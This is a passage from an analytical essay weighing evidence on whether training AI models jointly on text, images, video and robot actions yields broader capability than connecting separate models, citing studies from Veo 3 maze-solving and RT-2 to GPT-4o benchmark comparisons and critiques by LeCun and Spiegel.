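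The strongest unified system in this line of work is probably SenseNova-U1.5, from the Chinese company SenseTime. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports that the system beat the image generators Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2 on VBVR-Pro-Bench, where a model reasons by alternating between text and images. It also beat proprietary pipelines on OpenING, which tests whether a model can write and illustrate a coherent document. The OpenING result compares a unified system with orchestration, but the two did not use equal compute, and good illustrations do not necessarily show good reasoning. The reasoning result still lacks a control in which an equally strong language model calls a drawing program and uses the same amount of compute.

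### Video models that solve mazes

Developers train video generators to continue videos, not to solve puzzles. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Google's generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced solved the task. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle. The team tried 62 kinds of task informally, with 12 videos each, and measured seven more carefully, examining 18,384 videos in all.

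Veo 3's abilities ranged from outlining objects and removing backgrounds to showing which objects fit in a backpack and rolling a burrito. Wiedemer and colleagues call solving a task frame by frame "chain-of-frames", by analogy with chain-of-thought, since each frame can carry the solution a little further. A specialist model was still better at detecting edges, scoring 0.90 against Veo 3's 0.77. At separating the objects in simple pictures, Veo 3 scored 0.74 and the image model Nano Banana 0.73.

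The jump between versions was large. In mazes of 5 × 5 squares, Veo 3 found a legal route within ten tries 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which came out about half a year earlier. Ten tries make a big difference. If every maze were equally hard and every try independent, a success rate of p per try would give

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

within ten tries, and 78 percent would require a p of only about 14 percent. Since some mazes are harder than others, the true average per try must be at least that high. For Veo 2 the same calculation gives 1.5 percent. The extra tries are useful only if something can pick out the right video, which is easy for a maze and hard for a plan to carry a sofa downstairs.

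Veo 3 did worse than chance on visual analogies that involve rotating or reflecting a shape, although it handled changes of colour and size. It also couldn't show how to fold laundry or move a sofa through a small door. Its performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a task that involved completing a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random ones.

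The test is hard to apply here because the system that solved the mazes already had two parts. In Google's interface, a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. For sudoku, Wiedemer and colleagues think the solution probably came from the language model. To check the other cases, they gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation problem. But they didn't test the video model without the rewriter.

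In a more informative comparison, the researchers typed out each maze as characters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9 × 9 mazes. Working in pictures therefore seems to help as mazes get more complicated. But a language model can also write a short program that converts a clean drawing of a maze into a grid and searches it for a route. Such a program works for mazes of any size and takes almost no compute, whereas ten videos contain 1,920 frames. The study didn't include this control. If it had, mazes would very probably not have counted as an ability that only a combined system has. Tasks that are hard to write a program for, such as the burrito task, are better candidates, but the only evidence for that one is a handful of videos that the researchers judged themselves.

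Later work supports the claim that video models can handle many tasks more than the claim that they can reason. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a study of medical scans in which video models outlined organs and predicted later phases of a moving CT scan without special training. The paper itself concludes that video models do reasonably well at short spatial problems but are not yet reliable reasoners on their own, and struggle most with long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. It describes them as more promising when used alongside a separate reasoning model, which is orchestration.

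*SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a test of unified models on the same kind of puzzle. The model has to generate a series of still images, rather than a video, to get through a maze or complete a pattern. Generating a few images with text between them takes less compute than generating 192 frames of video, and the model can do the abstract part in words. If this approach keeps improving, models won't need video to solve such puzzles.

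### Planning with predicted views

A robot that can predict what its camera would show after each possible move can try out a route before taking it. Researchers call a model that makes such predictions a world model. Tong and colleagues gave their network four recent camera frames and a movement, and trained it to generate the next view. Earlier navigation models had a special input for movements, but this network received them as ordinary text, with the distance and turn written as numbers, and with no change to its design.

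To plan a route, the system also needs a picture of the destination. It then works as follows:

1. Draw up 120 candidate sequences of movements, each eight steps long.
2. Predict the view at the end of each sequence.
3. Compare each predicted view with the picture of the destination, using a measure of how different two images look to a trained network.
4. Choose the sequence whose final view is closest, or draw up new candidates similar to the best ones and repeat.

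The researchers compared the chosen routes with the correct ones. They started with a model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and added another 50 billion tokens of various kinds. More navigation data improved the routes moderately. Captioned images, plain text and ordinary video all improved them more, and video helped most. This transfer from data without robot commands to robot navigation explains why navigation data could shrink to 1 percent of 200 billion training tokens with little loss.

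One percent of that budget is still 2 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million examples, counting repeats, at 256 tokens a frame and five frames an example. So the result doesn't mean that a few demonstrations are enough.

The network also responded to commands of a kind absent from its navigation training. Given four frames and the instruction "get out of the shadow!", it generated a series of views in which the camera moved into the light. To do this, it had to connect a word with a region of the picture and then with a direction of travel. Neither a model trained only on numerical movements nor a language model without images could have done this. The responses to free-form commands therefore meet the first half of the test better than anything in the maze experiments.

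The second half remains open. Tong and colleagues show the free-form commands only as examples and report no success rate for them, and the navigation experiments compare mixtures of training data within a single design. The obvious alternative is to use two models. A vision-language model would find the edge of the shadow in the frame and write "turn 40 degrees left, go forward two metres", and a separate navigation model would carry out the instruction. An angle and a distance are easy to put into text, so this system might lose very little information between the two models.

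Planning this way also takes a lot of computation. If the network predicts a view for each of the eight steps, and each view takes as much computation as one of the team's generated pictures, then 120 candidates require 960 views and about 12 million token computations. With 1.5 billion active parameters, that is roughly 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 46 seconds on an H100 at the speed Epoch AI assumes. A robot in a corridor can't wait that long after every few steps, so practical systems will need faster prediction or far fewer candidates.

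Separate models can also plan by prediction. In *TrAct* (2026), a robot-control model proposes several movements and marks the path the robot's hand would follow in the camera image for each one. A video model generates what would happen along each path, and a vision-language model scores the outcomes. The models exchange paths and videos instead of captions, so this kind of orchestration avoids much of the loss the second premise describes.

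### From RT-2 to Gemini Robotics 2.5

Robots provide the clearest evidence that joining modalities can add abilities. In *RT-2* (2023), Zitkovich and colleagues at Google DeepMind further trained vision-language models of up to 55 billion parameters on a mixture of web data and recordings of robot arms, with every movement written as a string of tokens. Researchers now call the result a vision-language-action model. RT-2 succeeded about 62 percent of the time on objects, backgrounds and rooms missing from the robot recordings, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, RT-1. It could also pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for an extinct animal, although the robot recordings included no such request.

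The team also ran an experiment to isolate how much the earlier training on language and images helped the network control the robot. A 5-billion-parameter version that started from random weights succeeded on 9 percent of the unfamiliar tasks. A version of the same size that started from a vision-language model, and kept training on web data alongside the robot data, reached 44 percent.

From the web, RT-2 learned new situations in which to use motions it had already practised, but it learned no new motions. Most of this benefit might also be possible with separate models connected by text, since a vision-language model could send a small control network the name of the object to grasp. Zitkovich and colleagues compared RT-2 with a system of roughly this kind, called MOO, in which a vision-language model marks the object in the camera image for a controller based on RT-1. RT-2 did nearly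 twice as well. This comparison is the closest to a proper control in any of these cases, but the models were far from equal in size. The largest RT-2 has over a thousand times as many parameters as RT-1, which has 35 million.

The newest robots can do much more delicate work. DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running it took metal brackets out of mixed bins and arranged them in trays at two working Mercedes-Benz factories, with 96 percent success. DeepMind also tried more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including tying a ribbon on a gift box and pipetting liquid. Success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than for earlier versions, depending on the task.

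A rate of 96 percent is impressive for a robot with five-fingered hands but low for a factory. If it applies to each bracket and errors are independent, a tray of 20 brackets would be entirely right only 44 percent of the time, though the robot corrected some gaps by itself. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 percent to be difficult.

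These robots also needed practice on the particular job. Jeff Cardenas, who heads the robot's maker, Apptronik, attributed much of the improvement before the factory trial to a few weeks of additional training. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* says that DeepMind had trained the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, specifically for every task in its demonstration video. XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reports that the model succeeded 92 percent of the time on tasks such as unscrewing a light bulb but still struggled to tie a rubbish bag or close a ziplock bag. Adapting to another robot body takes less work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that a smaller version of the model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in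 a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

These abilities come from separate models working together. A planning model watches the room, talks to people, breaks a request into steps and checks whether each step worked, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe how the planner delegates movement to any action model a developer chooses. Google has therefore merged perception with movement, where fine visual detail matters at every moment, and kept long-term planning separate, much as OpenAI kept reasoning separate from speech in GPT-Live.

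Under the test, the action model has an ability that a language model and a camera don't have, but the figures compare it only with earlier versions of itself. A useful control would give the same robot a conventional motion planner, the same weeks of tuning, and a vision program that outputs every bracket's position. Factories already use such systems for rigid parts in known positions. The merged model's advantage is probably largest with ribbons and bags, whose shapes are hard to describe to another program.

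### Following a path drawn on an image

Rohin Shah's arrow test requires a robot to carry out an instruction drawn on an image. A robot can now follow a drawn path if its developers have trained it to. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first estimates how far away things are, then marks a path for the robot's hand on the camera image, and then outputs movements. A person can replace the model's path with their own sketch.

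To test this, the researchers put a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of a robot arm and asked it to pick up "the bowl". When the arm headed for one, a person drew a path to the other on a picture of the scene. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, 33 percentage points more often than when people corrected it in words. With 15 trials per model, 33 points is about five trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An advantage is still plausible, because a line drawn to one bowl can't be mistaken for an instruction about the other.

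More than a third of the robot model's training mixture was examples with a path drawn on the image, so the skill didn't come from merging alone. A path also shows the robot how to move, whereas Shah's arrow might only show the intended result and leave the robot to work out how to achieve it.

Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-VIFO*, tested something closer to the arrow. They added visual cues, such as geometric symbols, signs, hand gestures and written labels, to the camera images of simulated robots. The verbal instruction was only to follow the cue, so the cue alone specified the task. The test used 1,347 cues across 40 tasks. The table gives the results for seven vision-language-action models, in percent.

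| Model | Success with ordinary instructions | Success with any visual cue | Success with geometric cues | All four questions about the cue answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 1.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 16.6 |
| Action-Sketcher | 96.9 | 61.2 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| InstructVLA | 95.8 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 17.6 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 98.9 | 56.8 | 51.9 | 11.5 |
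| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 8.4 |

Every model was nearly perfect when the instruction came in words, but none succeeded more than 61 percent of the time when it came as a mark. Geometric cues, the type closest to an arrow, worked about half the time at best. The robots did even worse when the researchers placed labels and signs in the scene as physical objects, which the arm could cover or knock over. However, π0.5 followed a note telling it to stack cups on a real robot arm.

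The last column makes even the successes harder to interpret. It gives the share of cues for which a model correctly answered four questions: whether a cue was present, what it meant, which object it referred to and what to do. Action-Sketcher completed 61 percent of the tasks but answered all four questions correctly for only 2 percent of the cues. It may have learned to act on marks without being able to explain them, or it may have recognised a familiar scene and repeated a practised task. When Qian and colleagues removed the verbal instruction, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the task shown by the cue 60 percent of the time. It had never succeeded when told to follow the cue, apparently because the instruction was worded in an unfamiliar way.

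So a robot passes Shah's test when the mark is a kind of path it has practised, but only about half the time when the marks are less familiar. It may not pass the stricter test, because an orchestrated system could do this too. A vision-language model could interpret the arrow and send the coordinates of a path to a separate controller. This would take little data, since MolmoAct's path has at most five points, each with two coordinates that can take 256 values. That is 80 bits in all, about as much as five text tokens can carry. HAMSTER already works this way, with one model drawing the path and another following it. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred MolmoAct's paths to HAMSTER's, but did not compare how well the robots then carried out an arrow's instruction.

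### Spatial tasks and larger models

Nearly all these abilities involve space, movement or physical objects, such as finding a route, keeping track of a board, moving a camera out of a shadow, or grasping the right object. Sudoku seemed to be an exception, but a language model probably supplied the answer. The overall pattern matches the evidence on transfer during training, where images affected written problems about routes far more than problems of pure logic.

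Some of the pattern reflects what researchers chose to test. A team that builds a model to reason by drawing naturally tests it on mazes and geometry, and nobody in these studies checked whether drawing helps a model plan a budget or compare two contracts. There is less reason to expect generating images to help with those tasks. People do sketch timelines and diagrams for them, but a diagram of a contract consists of boxes and labels, which a language model can already produce in a few lines of code.

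There is less evidence about the effect of scale than the progress of products suggests. In a controlled comparison using the same kind of training, RT-2's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 44 percent with 5 billion parameters to 63 percent with 55 billion. Veo 3 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 also improved greatly on their predecessors, but their developers changed the data and training methods as well, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement came from size.

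A rise in s_M also doesn't imply a rise in G, because the orchestrated alternative has improved too as language models have become much better at writing code, using image tools and directing other models. If both rates rise by 20 points, the advantage of merging hasn't grown. To find out whether it grows with scale, researchers would have to build both kinds of system at several sizes. Free-form navigation commands and unfamiliar marks on an image would be good test tasks because both need language and vision at once and leave plenty of room for improvement.

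The robots also don't yet improve at everything at once, the way language models did between generations. GPT-4 was both more accurate than GPT-3 and useful for more kinds of work. According to UA.News, Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said at the launch of Gemini Robotics 2.5 that developers still have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and being able to do a broad range of them.

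## Integration compared with other routes to general capability

Some language models gained new modalities while also improving at almost everything else. Their scores before and after the modalities were added give a rough idea of how much those modalities contributed compared with developers' other methods, especially training models to reason.

### GPT-4 with and without images

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on 34 exams and coding tests, with and without image input. The table shows six of them.

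| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 | 161 | 163 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| USNCO (chemistry olympiad) | 24 | 38 | 36 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12 (the same for older students) | 30 | 48 | 60 |

Without images, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on 24 of the 34 exams and tied on the other ten. Adding the images raised seven of GPT-4's scores and lowered two. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A correct answer in the AMC contests is worth 6 points, so GPT-4 lost the equivalent of one question on the AMC 10 and gained two on the AMC 12. Its LSAT score rose by 2 points even though that exam is nearly all text.

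Most of the progress since GPT-3.5 therefore remained when the exams included no images. But training on images could still have raised the scores in both columns, because leaving images out of an exam doesn't remove what a model learned from images in training. OpenAI published few details of GPT-4's training data and didn't say how large a part images played in it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, found no sign that adding vision improved GPT-4's scores on tests of language understanding. The version with vision did worse than the text version on these tests, including those of common sense about how things look. They built only 656 test items for the whole study, and the two versions may have differed in ways other than vision.

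A test using Brazil's university admission exam bears on the second premise, that captions lose important information. In the exam's mathematics section, 43 percent of the questions require an image. According to *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023), GPT-4 Turbo with vision got 54.5 percent of the 2023 questions right without the images, 65.9 percent with them, and 75.0 percent when captions replaced them. These percentages fit an exam of 44 questions, so the model got four more right with captions than with images. On the 2022 exam, it did equally well with either. Captions of exam diagrams may be unusually helpful, because whoever writes them can tell which details matter. Still, at this stage the model lost more by processing the images itself than by relying on captions.

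### Gemini and the 2023 forecast

*Gemini will bring the next big timeline update* predicted that Google would scale up Gato's approach and leapfrog GPT-4. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes models trained on text, images, sound and video together from the start, although sound first passed through a separate speech model. The table compares the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, with GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

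| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), five examples in the prompt | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| MMLU, written reasoning with 32 attempts | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 74.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 95.3 | 87.8 |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| InfographicVQA (questions about infographics) | 75.1 | 80.3 |

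Ultra's median lead was about one point on the report's nine text tests and about two and a half points on its eight image tests. These differences are hard to interpret. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag raised Ultra's score on that test to 96.0, so a tiny amount of data can change a benchmark score by more than the typical gap between the two models.

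The two MMLU rows are more informative. In the second, the model writes out its reasoning 32 times and gives the most common answer if enough attempts agree. Otherwise, it gives a single answer without written reasoning. This method raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9, and Ultra was ahead only when it used the method. On MMMU, 32 attempts raised Ultra's score by 3.0 points, slightly more than its lead over GPT-4. Extra reasoning already raised scores on these tests by more than any gain from joint training.

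The public first got the middle-sized model, Gemini Pro, which Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* called roughly comparable to GPT-3.5. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), an outside evaluation, reports that Pro was far inferior to GPT-4 on text and code but better at translating idioms. Pro had the same joint training as the larger Gemini Ultra, so joint training did not make up for being a smaller model. Outside estimates put Ultra's training compute at more than twice GPT-4's.

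According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, longer than any model since. The index has no score for Ultra, but Google's own figures don't suggest a large gain in capability.

Google had shown that one model could learn four modalities and still match the best language model, which settled one of the worries raised in the post, that nobody would work out how to train such a model properly. But the large benefit did not appear. How much this should count against the forecast depends on how likely a first attempt was to succeed. In a forum discussion from that month, *Google DeepMind releases Gemini*, one commenter pointed out that releases like this have a high chance of providing weak evidence against powerful near-term AI and a low chance of providing strong evidence for it.

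The same reasoning works for joint training. Suppose someone gave the learning version of the argument a 20 percent chance of being true. If it was true, they expected a clear jump from Gemini with 50 percent probability, and if it was false, with 5 percent. After no jump appears, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percent. A clear jump would have raised the figure to 71 percent. On these invented numbers, Gemini should have made a believer noticeably less confident, but it was no refutation.

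### GPT-4o and the gains from reasoning training

OpenAI's GPT-4o followed in May 2024, with text, images and sound in one network. OpenAI reported that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and did better on other languages, vision and audio. Part of the improvement in other languages may have come from a new tokenizer rather than from combining modalities. The new tokenizer encoded the same greeting in 4.4 times fewer tokens in Gujarati than before and 1.1 times fewer in Spanish.

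Independent measurements also show only a small change on text. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives the model an index score of 128, against 126 for the version of GPT-4 Turbo from a month earlier. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it scored 49 percent against 47. METR's task length rose from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 9 minutes 10 seconds. The June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 9 index points apart, and task length grew eightfold between them. The move to GPT-4o was therefore about an eighth to a quarter as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by the index, and about a sixth as large by task length on a logarithmic scale.

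However, GPT-4o also cost half as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo. If its network was smaller, matching GPT-4 Turbo was an achievement, and merging modalities may have helped. OpenAI credited two years of efficiency work at every layer of its systems, which could have included merging, but it didn't single merging out.

The next table puts the figure in context with other pairs of releases. The same developer released both models in each pair within about five months of each other, and the table lists the main known difference between them. The scores come from the data that Epoch AI used to compare reasoning models with earlier ones.

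| Models | Main known difference | Index before | Index after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | One network for text, images and sound | 127.6 | 128.8 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B | Image encoder attached, language weights frozen | 125.5 | 125.7 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 | Further training on text and images | 146.1 | 148.2 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training | 133.1 | 139.7 | +6.6 |
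| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions | Reasoning training | 139.0 | 144.8 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | Reasoning training | 135.2 | 136.2 | +1.0 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are the most useful because all four models handle only text, so the gains of about six points can't come from added modalities. The Llama pair is a check on noise, since attaching an encoder to a frozen language model shouldn't affect its text performance at all. None of the three pairs that added modalities gained much more than two points, and the Kimi pair's gain could come entirely from extra training on text. The Gemini pair shows that reasoning training doesn't always help as much, at least in an early version.

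These are not controlled experiments. The margins of error are several points wide for the older models, and the index would not show an improvement in video understanding. It does measure general reasoning, which should improve if the fourth premise is true.

Giving a finished reasoning model more time also helps. In OpenAI's *simple-evals* benchmark results, o3 scores 78.6 percent on GPQA at its low reasoning setting and 83.4 percent at its high one. That 4.8-point gain is more than twice the two-point difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The best model on Epoch AI's list now has a task length of 17 hours 25 minutes, about 114 times GPT-4o's.

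Advocates of integration could point to the timing of the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the speedup in its index to April 2024, a month before GPT-4o and five months before OpenAI's first reasoning models. But this fitted date is imprecise, and the same analysis dates the speedup in task length to October 2024, just after the reasoning models came out. The text-only pairs also show that reasoning training can produce such gains without other modalities.

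Google trained its main models on video and sound from the beginning, but it made only two of the 13 models that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten and Anthropic one. If joint training on many modalities gave a decisive advantage, Google should have pulled ahead. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because many things besides modalities affect which company leads.

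### Progress in code

Some of the clearest progress of 2026 was in coding. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could, without human help, find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale.

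A model finds such flaws by working with code, so it doesn't have to merge with a video or sound generator to do difficult technical work. But Claude also accepts images, and we can't tell from these results whether training on images contributed anything. We also can't infer much from them about physical tasks. A model can practise on code for as long as its developers have chips to run it, because a program can mark each attempt as right or wrong. There is no such program for checking a washing machine repair, and a robot can attempt only so many repairs in a day.

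This difference helps explain why text and code have advanced so fast, and it suggests where the next gains are likely. In MirrorCode, a test Epoch AI developed with METR, models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July 2026 was 56 percent. Developers can check such work automatically, so they can train models to do it without adding a modality.

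### What Gemini Omni merges

Google went further with merging in May 2026, when it announced Gemini Omni. A user can give it images as a storyboard and a recording as a character's voice, and it produces a video with sound. It can also edit existing video on request, for instance by removing the noise from a beach recording. Dumitru Erhan, Shane Gu and Nicole Brichtova, who work on these systems at Google DeepMind, discussed it that summer in a panel recorded in AI Engineer's *Generative Media Beyond the Demo* (2026).

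Omni accepts many modalities, but Google still has separate models for different tasks. Gemini interprets images and video and answers in text, Omni generates video, and the Nano Banana family generates images. Gu's team was using an agent to connect Gemini's understanding to Omni, which is orchestration. Erhan said developers haven't quite unified understanding and generation yet, and knew of few leading models that are good at both for video.

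The reasons were partly practical. The newest Nano Banana model makes an image in about three seconds, and Erhan doubted that the same network could also be trained to produce 30 seconds of high-resolution video. Erhan guessed that there will still be several models in six months but that everything will probably be one model in five years. Brichtova said that the name Omni is a hint at a future Gemini with every modality as both input and output.

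The panel reported one clear success for merging. Veo 3, Google's earlier video model, generated pictures and sound together, while older systems made the pictures first and then adjusted the lips to fit separately generated speech. Erhan called the older results very bad. Speaking is a single event that produces both movement and sound, so a model that learns them together can keep them in time. Veo 3 thus makes use of the mutual information described in the third premise. However, this improves video and doesn't extend to reasoning about contracts.

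A gain in video quality is also hard to measure. Erhan described a test in which the team wrote descriptions of real videos, had Omni generate new videos from them, and asked people to compare the generated videos with the real ones. People mostly preferred Omni's, but Erhan warned that the generated clips could win by being sharper and having more pleasing skin tones without being more realistic. A user also noticed that the model tended to put wedding rings on people's hands, which the developers had missed.

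The panel was sceptical about transfer between distant modalities. Images and video clearly help each other, and sound belongs with video. But most researchers don't expect learning to write code to improve video generation, or the reverse, and training one network on both could waste compute. Their doubt about the fourth premise deserves some weight because they have good reason to be enthusiastic about merging and have access to experiments that Google hasn't published.

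### The case for learning from the physical world

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known advocates of merging. In April 2025, he said on the podcast Possible that Google would eventually combine Gemini with its Veo video models so that Gemini would better understand the physical world. A model that can generate realistic video must have learned something about how objects fall, bend and collide, and an assistant on a phone or in a robot needs the same knowledge.

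Gu made a more ambitious version of this argument on the panel, calling the video model a missing foundation for any AI meant to match humans. The idea is that once video models are reliable enough, a system could alternate between simulating a scene in video and reasoning about it in words.

One answer is that this is partly a matter of definition. If general AI has to include repairing a car, a system without vision and movement isn't general, however clever it is. That supports the breadth version of the argument, but it isn't evidence that vision makes the system better at law. Another answer comes from Gu, who expects a single model eventually but regards the choice between one model and several cooperating ones as an engineering question. If cooperating models can give a language model the same simulations, understanding the physical world doesn't require merging.

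Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, agrees that text is not enough but doubts that today's generative models are the right thing to merge. LeCun has often supported the first point with a calculation. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second, which gives

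16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes,

about 50 times as much. In LeCun's view, children learn how the world works mainly from this stream, and language comes later.

However, most of the bytes in that calculation repeat what the child saw a moment earlier. Kelli, a blind girl whom Landau and Gleitman studied, received almost no visual data and still learned to talk and reason on much the usual schedule. Her case weakens the argument from vision, but because she could touch and move, it doesn't weaken the broader claim that a learner needs contact with the world.

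LeCun's second point concerns the training method. A video generator has to predict every visible detail, including the exact pattern of suds in a washing machine, which nobody can predict. LeCun proposes training a network to predict a summary of what comes next. An encoder E turns the present frames x and the future frames y into vectors, a predictor P tries to get from one to the other, and the loss is

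‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

The encoder can leave out the suds and keep the drum's rotation. It could also output the same vector for every input, which would make the loss zero, so designers have to add something to prevent this. The trained predictor would then serve as a world model for planning.

If LeCun is right, connecting existing systems would bring little, and the large gain would come from a different kind of training. The record since 2023 counts against the stronger form of his view, that models trained mostly on text were close to a dead end. It fits the weaker form better, since AI's physical skills are still far behind its coding skills. Gemini Robotics 2, for example, still struggled to close a ziplock bag.

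### Spiegel's objection to joined modalities

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, June 2025) that gluing modalities together is sure to fail in the near term as a route to general AI. Spiegel starts from the claim that language models have learned rules about symbols and not a model of the world. One of the essay's examples is a network trained on the moves of Othello games. Researchers could reconstruct the board from the network's internal vectors, which many took as evidence of a world model. Later work found that the network relied on shortcuts that usually work in the training games but aren't rules of Othello, such as treating a square as empty if its name hadn't appeared before a certain other move.

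Spiegel adds that Othello is an easy case, because the list of moves fully determines the board. Any description of a kitchen leaves some details open. A model could learn from text alone that fridges don't go inside apples, because nobody writes that they do, without needing any idea of how big a fridge is.

The argument against merging itself starts with how developers usually do it. They train a part for each modality and then map everything into a common set of vectors. Giving matching items similar vectors oversimplifies how they relate, because one picture can have many correct captions and many movements can carry out one instruction. The common vectors also leave out details, which a separate decoder for each modality has to fill in. The system's representation of a concept is then spread over several decoders, which may be inconsistent with each other. Nobody has a store of data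 on bodies acting in the world comparable to the huge amounts of text and images from the web.

Experiments described earlier partly support the point about decoders. In the Meta and Oxford study, learning about a colour from captions and questions didn't help a network to draw it. But Tong and colleagues' network used largely the same experts to describe and generate images. How scattered the concepts are seems to depend on training as well as architecture.

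Spiegel's remedy is close to the forecast. Spiegel proposes one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. The model would see a page of text the same way it sees a road sign. This system would be more integrated than any released product, and it would differ from the usual approach mainly by learning through action. The essay is therefore a strong objection to connecting finished systems, but a much weaker one to joint training. Spiegel predicts that the benefit will come only with data from interaction.

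Spiegel's confidence about the near term looks less justified than it did in 2025, now that a robot built from a merged model sorts brackets in a car factory. The skills Spiegel lists, such as untying a knot and preparing food, are still a fair standard, and current systems haven't met it.

### Memory, practice and reliability

Other critics see different obstacles. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six missing abilities: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Only learning from video concerns a modality. The post also says that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That is hard to reconcile with the growth in task lengths from minutes to more than 17 hours, because long tasks such as rebuilding a large program require planning and some reliability.

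Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, is a more serious gap. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, and found little evidence that they learned from earlier games. A person who plays the same game ten times usually gets better at it, and that improvement doesn't come from better eyesight.

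Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did much better on a related test, ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark came out. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

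This comes close to separating the two handicaps in the dark-room thought experiment. The model and its senses stayed the same, and the only change was that it stopped forgetting. That removed nearly all of its failures, so at least on these games, it had failed mostly because it lacked memory rather than ability. However, the games are short, and learning within one game is easier than building up skill over weeks, which the board game was meant to test. No one has shown that a language model can build up skill over weeks without further training.

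Integration could improve reliability, but only by removing errors in the handoffs between models. Suppose a job passes through three separate models, and each of the two handoffs preserves everything important 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both handoffs succeed 0.97² ≈ 94 percent of the time, so merging the models could prevent failures in at most 6 percent of jobs. It would not prevent mistakes in the reasoning itself. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only about 61 percent of the time, even with no handoffs.

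### Language first, other modalities after

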